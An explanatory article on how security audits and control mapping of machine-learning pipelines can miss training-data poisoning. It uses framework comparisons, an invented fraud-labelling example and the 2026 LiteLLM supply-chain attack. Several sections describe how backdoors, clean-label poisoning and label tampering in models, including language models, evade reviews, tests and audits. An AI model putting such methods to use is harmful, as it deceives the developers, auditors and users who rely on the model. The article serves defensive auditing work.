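# How security assessments of machine learning pipelines detect training data poisoning

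## What is training data poisoning, and what does a security audit check?

Training data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or removing data that a machine learning model learns from, to change how the model behaves. The model learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit thousands or billions of examples, so anyone who controls some of the examples can influence its behaviour. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers next poisoned spam filters, in 2008, and have since poisoned malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

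A security audit is a structured check of whether an organisation's protective measures exist and work. Auditors developed its methods for ordinary information systems, where the things to protect are mostly programs, accounts and stored records. A company that trains models must also protect its training data, which shapes the models in ways that can't be seen by reading the code. Whether an audit would detect poisoning depends first on where the data came from and who could alter it before training.

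### The steps of a pipeline, and who can alter data at each

A pipeline is the series of steps from collecting and labelling data, through training and evaluation, to release and retraining. The steps are much the same for a fraud detector and a chatbot, though the data differs.

Outsiders can most easily tamper with training data during collection. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, copy much of their training text from the public web, where an outsider can add text by publishing a page. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, notes that the image dataset LAION-400M is such a list. According to NIST, an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new material at the old addresses.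 Other data comes from suppliers. A supplier, or anyone who breaks into its systems or intercepts the transfer, can alter a dataset before it arrives.

Labelling attaches the right answer to each example, such as "fraudulent" for a payment or "stop sign" for a picture. The annotators who do this may be contractors on an outside platform. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a language model into 32 stages according to who has access to what. It counts annotators as insiders because they have legitimate access and can corrupt a label as they create it.

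Next, engineers clean the data by dropping duplicates, fixing formats and filtering out unwanted material, mostly with scripts and third-party software libraries. Those libraries run inside the development environment, and OWASP warns that a malicious one could reach the training data. The library's author doesn't need any connection to the company. The cleaned data is then stored, perhaps for months, and can be changed by an employee with write permission or by someone who has stolen that employee's password. The thief's changes appear in the access log under the employee's name.

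During training, the person who configures the run decides which files are used to train the model, and could substitute others. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training that fits a general model to a particular job. For a language model, it commonly uses sample answers written by people and people's rankings of the model's answers. Batzolis and colleagues treat these as separate stages because data curators can poison the sample answers, while evaluators can poison the rankings. Developers may gather both from large numbers of participants. Since these datasets are far smaller than the web text, a single contributor can supply a larger share of the data.

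During evaluation, engineers run the trained model on examples they kept out of training. Changing these examples doesn't affect what the model learns, so it isn't strictly poisoning, but someone who can edit the test set can delete the cases that would have exposed a problem. Release involves other people, including the operators of public hubs where companies share models and the maintainers of the software that loads them. Training is finished by then, so they can tamper only with the model itself. A company that builds on a downloaded model may still inherit the effects of any poisoned data used to train it.

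Many models are later retrained on data from their own use, so their users supply some of the training data. In OWASP's example, fake accounts post glowing reviews of a product, a shop's recommendation system is trained on those reviews, and the shop then recommends the product more often. NIST gives an example from industrial control systems, where attack detectors are often retrained on recent sensor readings because normal operation drifts over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while those readings are collected can train the detector to accept such signals, and it will then miss the real attack.

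### What attackers try to achieve

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make a model perform worse overall. NIST calls this availability poisoning because the model becomes too unreliable to use. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, the researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail.

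A targeted attack changes the model's answers on a few chosen cases without changing the rest. In an example from a July 2026 legal article on Mondaq, someone who can edit labels at a payments company might mark fraudulent transactions as legitimate. If the attacker does this only for payments to one merchant, the model learns to approve fraudulent payments to that merchant, while its accuracy over millions of other payments hardly changes.

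A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In 2017 researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the researchers' choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Somebody has to present the trigger later, so the attacker needs some influence over the model's inputs as well as its training data. In a language model the trigger can be a word, a phrase or something subtler. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks in which the trigger is the syntax of a sentence.

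Fendley and colleagues also describe how researchers score such attacks. The attack success rate is how often the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. Clean performance is how well the model does on untouched inputs. An attacker planting a backdoor wants a high success rate without a drop in clean performance, which would raise suspicion.

An attacker who controls labels can attach wrong ones, but a reviewer may catch them by comparing each example with its label. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example still has the label a human would give it. For example, attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, where anti-virus tools or other outside methods assign the labels. The attacker can't choose the label, but can add a feature to a harmless file that a malware detector will learn to associate with "harmless". A reviewer would find that the file was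 correctly labeled. Researchers have planted backdoors in malware detectors without controlling the labels, although NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels. Clean-label poisoning is defined by what the attacker can change, so it can serve any of the aims above.

### Bad data, altered weights and prompt injection

Training data also contains errors that no attacker introduced. Labellers get tired and make mistakes, records go out of date, and web pages contain false statements that their authors believed. OWASP puts accidental falsehoods outside the scope of security, and the Mondaq article uses "poisoning" only for deliberate manipulation, because the investigation, legal analysis and repair all differ. But a wrong label looks the same whether a contractor entered it by mistake or was bribed to, so an auditor who finds one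 still has to determine its cause.

An attacker can tamper with a model's weights without changing the training data. This is usually called model poisoning, and it includes editing the stored parameters, altering the training code and supplying a ready-made model with malicious behaviour built in. Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for changes to the training data, while others also use it for changes to the training procedure. The distinction matters to auditors because even a perfect inspection of the training data would not reveal that somebody had edited the weights afterwards.

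Prompt injection happens while a trained model is in use, and it does not change the model's weights. In the indirect form, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process, such as a web page that a chatbot fetches to answer a question. OWASP extends the term data poisoning to documents that a system retrieves and adds to the model's input, reasoning that they influence the model much as training data does and need the same protection. NIST distinguishes the two attacks by what the attacker controls, which is training data in poisoning and runtime resources in indirect prompt injection. The same web page can be used for both if a chatbot reads it today and a crawler later collects it for a training set.

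### Controls, frameworks and evidence

The basic unit of an audit is the control, a measure meant to prevent or detect a security failure. One example is a company rule that a second engineer must review any new dataset and sign a ticket before it enters training. An alarm on the storage system is also a control. A framework is a published set of security requirements or criteria. Control mapping means matching a company's controls to those requirements and recording which requirements the company meets. For example, the two-person review might be matched to a requirement to authorise changes to important data. A company can map the same set of controls to several frameworks. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, publishes a table that matches its own criteria to NIST's catalogue of controls, according to arc42's *SOC 2* page.

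Evidence is anything that supports an entry in the mapping, such as the written rule, the signed tickets, a configuration file or an employee's account of how the team works. Scope is the set of systems, suppliers and dates that the audit covers. If it excludes the labelling contractor, a favourable conclusion does not apply to the labels. Evidence may also be scarce at the stages where poisoned data enters. Batzolis and colleagues matched three governance frameworks to their 32 stages and found that the provisions that produce evidence cluster around distribution and deployment, which come much later than the choice of data.

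NIST defines an assessment as checking whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome, a definition that OpenSSF's *Assessment* glossary entry repeats. Auditors divide this into design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control has design effectiveness if it would achieve its purpose when carried out as described. If the second engineer sees only a dataset's name and size, the review is poorly designed to find poison, however faithfully the team performs it. A control has operating effectiveness if people carried it out as described throughout a given period. A well-designed review fails on this count if the team skipped it for six rushed datasets in March.

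### Examine, interview, test

NIST's guide for assessors is *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, known as SP 800-53A. NIST (2022) published the fifth revision and patched it in November 2023. The guide gives assessors three methods for gathering evidence.

Examining means reading, inspecting or observing. An assessor examining the two-person review might read the policy, go through the tickets or watch an engineer carry out a review. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* distinguishes reading about an activity from watching it, and sets levels of effort for each. An assessor reading a document at the basic level looks for the required content and obvious errors, while the top level requires a thorough and detailed analysis.

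In an interview, the assessor talks with people in the organisation and can learn things the tickets do not record, for instance that engineers approve each other's datasets in a batch on Friday afternoons. NIST's *Test* entry defines testing as exercising something under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. The assessor could submit an unsigned dataset, for example, and see whether the pipeline rejects it.

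NIST does not expect every assessment to use all three methods on everything. The organisation chooses the combination that gives enough confidence at an acceptable cost, and a basic assessment looks at a representative sample. An assessment can therefore follow the guide and still consist mostly of reading. Even the test in the example checks only whether the pipeline rejects an unsigned dataset, not how it would handle a signed dataset that contains poison.

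### SOC 2 reports

Companies that buy software services often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on the seller's controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Zeltser calls such a report the baseline expectation for software providers that sell to large firms in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*.

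The reports come in two types, which Bourke (2016) describes in *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC*. A Type I report covers the description of the system and the design of its controls as of a specified date. A Type II report adds the auditor's opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, and includes the auditor's tests and their results. In one such test, described by the Cloud Security Alliance, the auditor samples employees who left during the period and confirms that the company revoked their access and documented it. For the dataset review, a Type I auditor would consider whether the rule, as it stood on 30 June, suited its purpose. A Type II auditor would also sample the datasets that entered training between January and June and look for a signed ticket for each.

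That makes a Type II report much stronger evidence, but it is still evidence about controls. According to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the auditor's opinion concerns whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its service commitments and system requirements. The auditor does not vouch for each record in the system. The company also has considerable influence over what the auditor sees. It sets the boundary of the system and picks the auditor, as Zeltser points out, and it may exclude a subcontractor's services from the system description. The AICPA is revising the criteria and is taking comments on a draft update until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

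### How poison can pass both the controls and the tests

Suppose that a labelling contractor at the payments company takes a bribe to mark one merchant's fraudulent payments as legitimate. She logs in with her own account and labels payments, as her job requires. The second engineer opens the batch, sees plausible labels in the right format, and signs the ticket. When the auditor samples the period's datasets, she finds a signed ticket for every one. The contractor had permission to label the data and the review took place, but the poisoned labels are still in the training set. Poisoned data can pass the same checks when it comes from a web page that the crawler was supposed to collect or a review by a registered customer.

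Testing the finished model usually reveals general degradation, because standard measures such as accuracy fall sharply, but targeted poisoning and backdoors can leave those measures almost unchanged. In OWASP's example, an attacker fills the training set of an autonomous missile's camera system with pictures of houses labelled "fighter plane". A good test set may expose the error because it will contain houses. But if the attacker mislabels only houses with a white cross on the door, the model passes, because such houses do not normally occur and the test set has none. A reviewer also cannot search the model for the backdoor, as they would search a program for malicious code, because the model's parameters are numbers that people cannot interpret.

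## How can an audit that maps controls to a framework pass a poisoned pipeline?

The payments company's contractor got her false labels past a review that the company had designed for itself. A published framework might have required something stricter, but a company can meet every requirement in a framework and still train on false labels if none of the required checks could find them. The risk is greater because employees don't always carry out controls as written, but poison can get through even when they do.

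### What the frameworks require

A company looking for requirements on poisoned data can choose from several documents. NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a general guide to managing the risks of AI; AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks; and control overlays, which adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European security standard. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. OWASP's guide to development-time threats is part of its AI Exchange, a free collection of security guidance.

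| Framework | Status | What it requires on poisoned data | Least evidence an assessor could reasonably accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Voluntary; NIST is revising it | Evaluate and document security and resilience; the text names data poisoning as a concern | A written security evaluation |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Final, March 2025 | Nothing; it describes attacks and defences | None |
| NIST control overlays | Optional; outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | Existing security controls, adapted to AI | The usual control evidence, extended to AI systems |
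| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Manage data security, quality and provenance | Procedures and data records |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | Minimum measures across the system's life, with poisoning among the threats | A record for each measure |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; high-risk duties start December 2027 | Measures against poisoning "where appropriate" | Technical documentation of the measures |
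| OWASP AI Exchange | Free guidance | Checks for malicious changes as well as ordinary errors | Results of those checks, ideally on known poisoned data |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to look for poison. It calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on training data, but only "where appropriate", which lets the system's provider judge first what the system needs. Dhiman (2026) reports in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The list includes systems that score people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud model may never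 come under Article 15.

The AI RMF is much looser. It mentions data poisoning as a common security concern, but it only calls for the organisation to evaluate and document the system's security and resilience, and doesn't specify how. AI 100-2 explains poisoning in far more detail, but it is a taxonomy with no requirements, so a company can't comply with it. If a company's policy cites it, an auditor can conclude only that someone there knows of the threat.

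NIST's overlays, which adjust existing security controls for a particular use, may eventually connect the two. The controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of about a thousand detailed controls for ordinary information systems. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, pointed out that AI had no equivalent catalogue. Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, quotes the August 2025 concept paper for the overlays, which includes training data security among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which includes fraud classifiers, and invited comments by 13 February to consider for a first public draft. The overlays won't set a minimum, however, because NIST lets organisations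 adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they find relevant.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the framework that leads to a certificate. According to Dhiman, it has 38 controls under nine objectives, and accredited bodies usually certify an organisation for three years and audit it annually. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not any particular model. OWASP compared the standard with its own list of controls and found that the standard covers data quality briefly, with no approach to detecting malicious changes, and mentions provenance only briefly.

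ETSI's standard is newer and more specific to security. According to Wired-Gov, which carries British government notices, it sets minimum measures for the whole life of an AI system. Wired-Gov also says that it builds on a British code of practice, which the government plans to align with the standard. EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists no EU directive or regulation beside the standard in its catalogue, so a company that meets the standard can't assume that it also meets the AI Act.

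OWASP's guidance gives the most direct warning that standard data quality checks, which look for accidental errors, are not enough to catch data that an attacker has altered on purpose. It recommends using statistical methods to find unusual samples and suggests testing those methods on datasets known to be poisoned. However, no law or certificate requires anyone to follow this guidance.

### An invented example: the lender and the 400 labels

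Suppose a lender retrains its fraud classifier every week on 2 million transactions, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. An outside firm supplies the labels. One of its employees, who is authorized to label transactions, marks all 400 of the week's frauds at gift-card sellers as legitimate. The false labels affect 0.02% of the transactions and 4% of the frauds. Suppose also that the classifier learns from them to approve fraudulent gift-card purchases. A real classifier might not learn the pattern as completely, but an auditor can't rely on it failing to.

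The auditor first checks access and finds that only named people can write labels and that their accounts can't change anything else. The labeller's account is correctly on the list. The encryption is also sound, so outsiders can't read or alter the label file in storage or on its way to the lender, but the labels were already false when the system encrypted them.

The lender also logs who set each label and when. It follows OWASP's recommendation to watch for suspicious changes to data, such as edits outside office hours. But the labeller made her changes on weekday mornings at her usual pace, so her entries look like everyone else's. If somebody later suspected her, investigators could use the log to find every label she had set, which would make the repair much quicker.

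The next control is change approval. Before each retraining, a second engineer checks the number of rows, the format and the share of frauds, then reads 500 random rows and signs a ticket. The recorded share of frauds has dropped from 0.50% to 0.48%, well within the lender's normal weekly variation. There is about a 10% chance that the 500 rows include any of the 400 false labels. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the engineer would have to read about 15,000 rows, and would then have to recognise that the label was wrong. The auditor samples tickets, not transactions, and finds that every retraining has a signature.

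The labelling firm has answered the lender's supplier questionnaire truthfully. It screens its staff, trains them in security and has a plan for handling incidents. The lender didn't ask whether a second person relabels some transactions without seeing the first label, and the firm doesn't do this.

The remaining check, the model's test score, depends on what the model learned, but it also misses the poisoning because the same labeller labelled the test data. The lender sets aside a random tenth of the transactions for testing. These 200,000 transactions contain 1,000 real frauds, about 40 of which are gift-card frauds with false labels. Suppose a classifier trained on honest labels would catch 90% of the frauds of every type, or 900 in all. The poisoned classifier misses all 40 gift-card frauds and catches 90% of the other 960, or 864, so its true catch rate is 86.4%. But the lender's software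 counts only the 960 frauds that were labelled correctly, and 864 out of 960 is 90%, the same score the classifier trained on honest labels would get.

Overall accuracy even improves very slightly, because the software counts 96 missed frauds for the poisoned classifier and 100 for the unpoisoned one, with all other errors the same. Correct test labels would help only if the lender looked beyond overall accuracy. The poisoned classifier actually misses 36 more frauds than the unpoisoned one, which lowers accuracy over 200,000 predictions by 0.018 percentage points. The drop in the catch rate from 90% to 86.4% would be easier to notice.

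All six controls would have given practically the same results if the labeller had been honest, so the auditor can't use them as evidence that the labels are true. An auditor who credits them against a requirement on poisoning is using them as that evidence. The controls are still worth having, because without them a stranger could have rewritten the whole file.

### Why the mapping shows no gap

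An auditor using a general security standard may find that **no requirement covers the threat**. OWASP notes that ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, doesn't explicitly cover the environment where engineers develop models. The standard can still protect training data if the company thinks to add that data to its list of assets. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning, but OWASP found no method there for detecting malicious changes. The lender's labels have the right format and permitted values, so they satisfy ordinary quality rules.

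This kind of gap is hard to see in a mapping because each row is a requirement. An auditor can spot a missing control by its empty cell, but a requirement missing from the framework has no row to check. Ee and colleagues identified a related weakness in frameworks that group security activities by function, as the AI RMF does, because it can be hard to evaluate which threats they cover. They recommended using such frameworks alongside a catalogue of attack techniques, and suggested building on MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. If the lender's auditor had started from a list of attacks, one row might have read "authorised labeller enters false labels", and the empty cell beside it would have been obvious.

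The lender's access rules and encryption keep outsiders away from the labels but don't show whether the labels are true. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) reports a comparable weakness in the rules that the IRS, the American tax agency, sets for protecting tax data. The rules describe how to restore a system from a backup after a break-in but don't require technicians to check the backup first, so a technician could follow them and restore a copy that the attacker had already infected. The lender's backups would also restore corrupted data, because they contain the 400 false labels.

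Stevens and colleagues also examined the tax agency's procedure for listing the devices on a network. The procedure doesn't require anyone to compare the devices present with those that should be there, so a rogue machine could be listed as legitimate. An inventory of datasets can fail in the same way. It may list every file with the correct name, owner and location and still include a poisoned one.

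**One broad control can count towards many requirements.** At the lender, the access list might count towards data security in ISO/IEC 42001, security and resilience in the AI RMF, and several of ETSI's minimum measures. The mapping then has several ticks that look like separate evidence, but they all depend on the same list, so none of them can reveal a false label if the list can't.

Crosswalks, tables that match the clauses of one framework to those of another, make this easier. Dhiman considers them useful but in places misleading, because matching the frameworks' wording doesn't remove the differences between them. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, applies to an organisation's management, while Article 15 applies to a particular system. A company that matched the two could present its certificate as evidence about a model that nobody had tested. Dhiman proposes a single library of controls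 and evidence shared across frameworks, with a separate judgement under each framework about what the evidence shows.

Agreement between frameworks can also mean little because one may have copied the other. Stevens and colleagues found 81 issues in the tax agency's rules, 40 of them in a section the agency had copied from older versions of SP 800-53, which NIST had since revised twice. If two standards share a text, a company that satisfies both has met the same requirements twice, and both standards have the same gaps.

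The example also depends on **a supplier outside the scope of the audit**. The auditor examined the lender's systems, but the false labels came from the labelling firm, and the only evidence about that firm was its own answers to a questionnaire. OWASP considers ISO's general supplier controls sound within their scope, but found that they don't cover data provenance. A company can therefore manage the contract well and still know little about how the supplier produced the data.

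Some of the odder results in *Compliance Cautions* came from limits on what the standards covered. The version of the payment-card industry's standard it examined required safeguards only for the part of a network that held card data. An organisation could pass with no security anywhere else, even though an attacker might get into a neighbouring part of the network and move across. The tax agency's rules let an organisation remove the protections from tax data if it replaced that data with identical information from another source. In both cases the data was in as much danger as before, even though the standard no longer applied.

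Finally, **the evidence may be a policy document**. If a framework requires the organisation to evaluate and document its security, a document can satisfy that requirement. Suppose the lender has a policy that engineers must check new training data for "significant anomalies". The auditor reads it and counts it towards data quality. The engineers follow the policy every week, but it doesn't define an anomaly or explain how to search for one, and nobody would consider a drop of 0.02 percentage points in the share of frauds significant. The control lacks design effectiveness because the policy gave the engineers no way to find the false labels.

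Real standards contain similar wording. The tax agency requires a review of access policies every three years or after a "significant change", but doesn't define the phrase or say who should do the review. Stevens and colleagues remarked that a recruiter with no security training would qualify. They also found two checks in the payment-card standard that the assessor had to perform only if the company had chosen to adopt a particular control, so a company worried about penalties might do better without it. They rated this a low risk, but the incentive could matter for poison detectors. Because detectors make mistakes, a lender that installs one gives the auditor something to criticise, and it may be able to avoid failing that row of the audit by not having one.

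### How common are such gaps?

The lender is invented, and the oddities quoted from real standards might be rare, but *Compliance Cautions* reports a count of security issues in three real standards. Six researchers read the tax rules, and smaller groups read the payment-card standard and one for the North American electricity grid. They assumed that an organisation followed every line perfectly, and looked for anything that would still leave it insecure. They found 148 issues: 81 in the tax rules, 46 in the card standard and 21 in the electricity standard.

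Experts from partner organisations then assessed 49 of the issues, which the researchers chose partly at random but with a preference for those they considered most dangerous. The experts confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected three. An issue counted as confirmed if the expert had seen it or its consequences in a working organisation. For the tax rules, two officials from New York City's cybersecurity agency could look for the problems directly on a network they administered.

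The experts confirmed 35 of the 40 issues they assessed in the tax and card standards, but only one of nine in the electricity standard. The electricity expert, who had helped write many of the grid standards, explained that other documents in the same family cover much of what this one leaves out. The researchers had read each document alone, so a company that follows several standards may be safer than an audit of one suggests. However, the copying from SP 800-53 shows that the extra standards won't always fill the gap.

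The study read the standards literally, which is a fair model of an audit because all four experts had seen auditors use them as line-by-line checklists. It is still reasonable to object that nobody should read a standard this way, and NIST maintained that it had never meant compliance programmes to serve as audit checklists. The study can't show how often standards miss poisoned training data, since none of the three it examined was about AI.

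Madhavan and colleagues applied the method to AI frameworks in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read the AI RMF, the British data protection regulator's AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI, line by line. They recorded a concern wherever following the text could compromise security, then rated its probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4 and combined the two into a risk score. Four industry experts reviewed a selection of the concerns, and a concern passed if at least three agreed.

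The researchers ended up with 136 concerns, some of which clearly relate to poisoning. The British toolkit suggests, but doesn't require, that organisations map how data flows through their systems. Madhavan and colleagues warned that poisoned data could go unnoticed as a result. At the lender, such a map would at least have shown that every label came from one outside firm.

Their headline figures are more dramatic. They report that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, and that 80% of high-risk concerns in the British toolkit remain unresolved. It would be natural to read this as meaning that the frameworks fail to cover most threats to AI systems. The formula measures something else:

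gap percentage = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns) × 100

This percentage shows what share of the flaws the researchers found were, in their judgment, serious. It can't show how much a framework covers, because the calculation leaves out threats that the framework handles well. A framework that dealt properly with a thousand threats and had ten flaws, eight of them serious, would score 80%. A nearly useless framework would get the same score if 80% of its flaws were serious.

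The figures also don't match the paper's own counts. Its chapters on the three frameworks give the number of concerns the researchers placed at each risk level, so readers can redo the division.

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Share the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75.00% |
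| British toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80.00% |

On these counts the three frameworks are almost level, and the ranking that puts the British toolkit last no longer holds. Elsewhere the paper gives 56.41% for the NIST framework, and one of its tables swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. Quoting any of the percentages as a measure of how well a framework protects against poisoning would be unwise.

The list of concerns is more useful than the arithmetic, but it also rests on judgement. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, which shows they applied their definition consistently, but people with similar training can make the same mistake. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on a small panel of experts and may have missed some concerns. Their complaint is about organisations that use documents like the British toolkit and ALTAI as security guides. They grant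 that the toolkit exists to protect people's rights and ALTAI to promote trustworthy AI, and they don't accuse either of failing at its purpose. The complaint holds despite the problems with the numbers, and it applies to an auditor who accepts a mapping to ALTAI as evidence that a pipeline is secure.

### What control mapping is good for

Mapping is still useful because it is good at finding missing controls. If the lender had kept its labels in a folder that every employee could edit, a comparison with almost any security standard would have exposed the mistake. An attacker with that access wouldn't need to bribe a labeller and could alter far more than 400 records. Teams that build models may not have thought of their data as something to protect, so a list compiled by other people is a sensible place to start.

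A common list also lets a customer compare suppliers. If two labelling firms answer the same questions about staff screening and access, the lender can see that one of them has no process for removing former employees' accounts, which could stay hidden if each firm described its security in its own terms. The comparison covers only what is on the list, so two firms with identical answers may check their labels very differently.

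Organisations can also improve a shared standard, which changes the rules for everyone who follows it. When Stevens and colleagues sent their findings to the group working on the next version of the payment-card standard, they learned that the new draft already extended the safeguards from part of the network to all of it. A requirement to have a second person check a sample of training labels could spread in the same way, but revising a standard can take years. The electricity expert promised to raise the researchers' findings with the groups that revise the grid standards, but the next update was years away. The tax agency sent only automated replies.

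A later survey suggests that most companies do not stop once they have filled in the table, contrary to the strongest argument against mapping. For *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) questioned 40 security professionals in six sectors, including government, health care and education. Only 10 thought compliance protected their organisations adequately from most threats, while 23 thought it didn't and seven were unsure. Thirty-seven said their organisations had added measures beyond what their standards required, including seven of the 10 who thought compliance was adequate.

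These are the participants' own accounts, and some may have counted a measure as extra when a standard required it. People who volunteer for a survey about going beyond compliance may also be unusually keen to do so. Only one participant worked in finance, the lender's sector, and that person believed the sector's standards were sufficient because there were so many of them.

The measure that organisations most often added was multi-factor authentication, which makes people prove their identity in more than one way when they log in. The lender's labeller would have passed that check. Seven participants said that compliance didn't protect them adequately from insiders, which is closer to the lender's problem. Twenty-one mentioned that past incidents had prompted their organisations to add measures. A break-in or a public leak can have that effect, but a poisoned fraud classifier may not cause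 anything that looks like an incident. The lender would lose money on gift-card purchases, and might assume the losses were part of the fraud that its classifier normally misses.

The organisations of sixteen participants used threat modelling, in which a team works through how an attacker might succeed and what would stop them. It starts with the attack instead of the requirement, and it could have led the lender to ask who checks the labeller's work.

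## How does documented security differ from security in operation?

Suppose the lender asks who checks the labeller's work and writes a new rule. Before each weekly retraining, its own analysts will label 15,000 random transactions without seeing the outside firm's labels, then investigate every disagreement. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 400 false labels. The rule is well designed, and the auditor can fill in the empty cell. But at 30 seconds a transaction, the labelling takes 125 hours a week, which is more than three full-time analysts can do, and the lender hasn't hired anyone to do it.

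By June the analysts are labelling 3,000 transactions in most weeks and none in the busiest. A sample of 3,000 has only a 45% chance of including a false label. The written rule still requires 15,000, so an auditor who reads it will believe the lender runs a check about twice as likely to work as the one its staff perform.

### How practice drifts from the document

Deadlines cause much of the gap between documented security and security in operation. The lender retrains its model every Monday because fraudsters change their methods, and somebody will notice the money lost if the model is late. Skipping a check has no visible effect, so after a few weeks without relabelling, the team has some reason to believe that the check was excessive.

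The first time the analysts fall short, they ask their manager for an exception, and she approves it for one week. In the next busy week, they cite her earlier email. Nobody has set an end date for the exception or asked how many weeks it has covered, so the smaller sample becomes normal. Each decision was reasonable, but together they cut the control by four-fifths, which no one had decided to do.

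Alerts can also fail when most of them are false alarms. Suppose a script emails the analysts whenever their label differs from the firm's, and honest people disagree about 2% of transactions. A full weekly sample of 15,000 transactions then produces about 300 honest disagreements and, on average, three caused by the bribed labeller. An analyst who has opened several hundred of these emails and found only borderline cases will probably stop reading them closely. The script still runs, and a screenshot of it would satisfy an auditor who wanted evidence of monitoring.

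The lender also keeps a year of logs recording who set each label, but reading them isn't part of anyone's job, so nobody has noticed that one account marked every gift-card fraud as legitimate.

Documents go out of date even when everyone follows them. The lender's diagram of its pipeline dates from January. In April an engineer noticed that the fraud team kept a spreadsheet of corrected labels and added a script that merges it into the training data. The script runs after relabelling, so anyone who can edit the spreadsheet can now change labels without an analyst checking them. The analysts still carry out every step in the diagram. The script also improved the data, since the corrections were mostly right, so it would be wrong to treat every departure from the document as simply a weakness.

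The last source of error is the audit itself. A week before the auditor arrives, the manager finds four weeks with no relabelling ticket and asks the team to "complete the paperwork". Some team members may think they are only tidying the records. The auditor receives 26 signed tickets for 26 weeks, but four record work that nobody did.

### The March attack on LiteLLM

In 2026 the company behind LiteLLM, a program many AI developers use, had several of these failures and published enough detail to date each one. LiteLLM is open source and lets an application send requests to more than 100 language models through one interface. A machine that runs it often holds many keys, which are strings of characters that programs use in place of passwords. Developers commonly install it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

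On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, according to *Security Townhall Updates* by LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026). The added code searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identified as not belonging to the company.

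The attackers had got in through a security check. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner, without restricting it to a fixed version, and attackers had already compromised Trivy. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so the scanner could read them. An auditor who asked only whether the company scanned its software would have correctly found that it did, but would not have learned that the scanner had access to those credentials.

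A company's procedure for receiving warnings is of little use if an attacker can close them. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the firm, which was outside the project, reported the release to PyPI. On GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, the project owner's account closed a public warning as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled the page with spam. FutureSearch inferred from this that the attackers very probably controlled the account.

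One victim, Mercor, supplies training data to AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It said that it was one of thousands of organisations the attack had affected. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the stolen material appears to include identity documents and face and voice biometrics. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including internal messages and videos of contractors interacting with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor had not confirmed the amount or that the data was genuine. Biometric Update also cites press reports that the thieves may have reached datasets used by Mercor's clients, and that Meta paused its work with the company.

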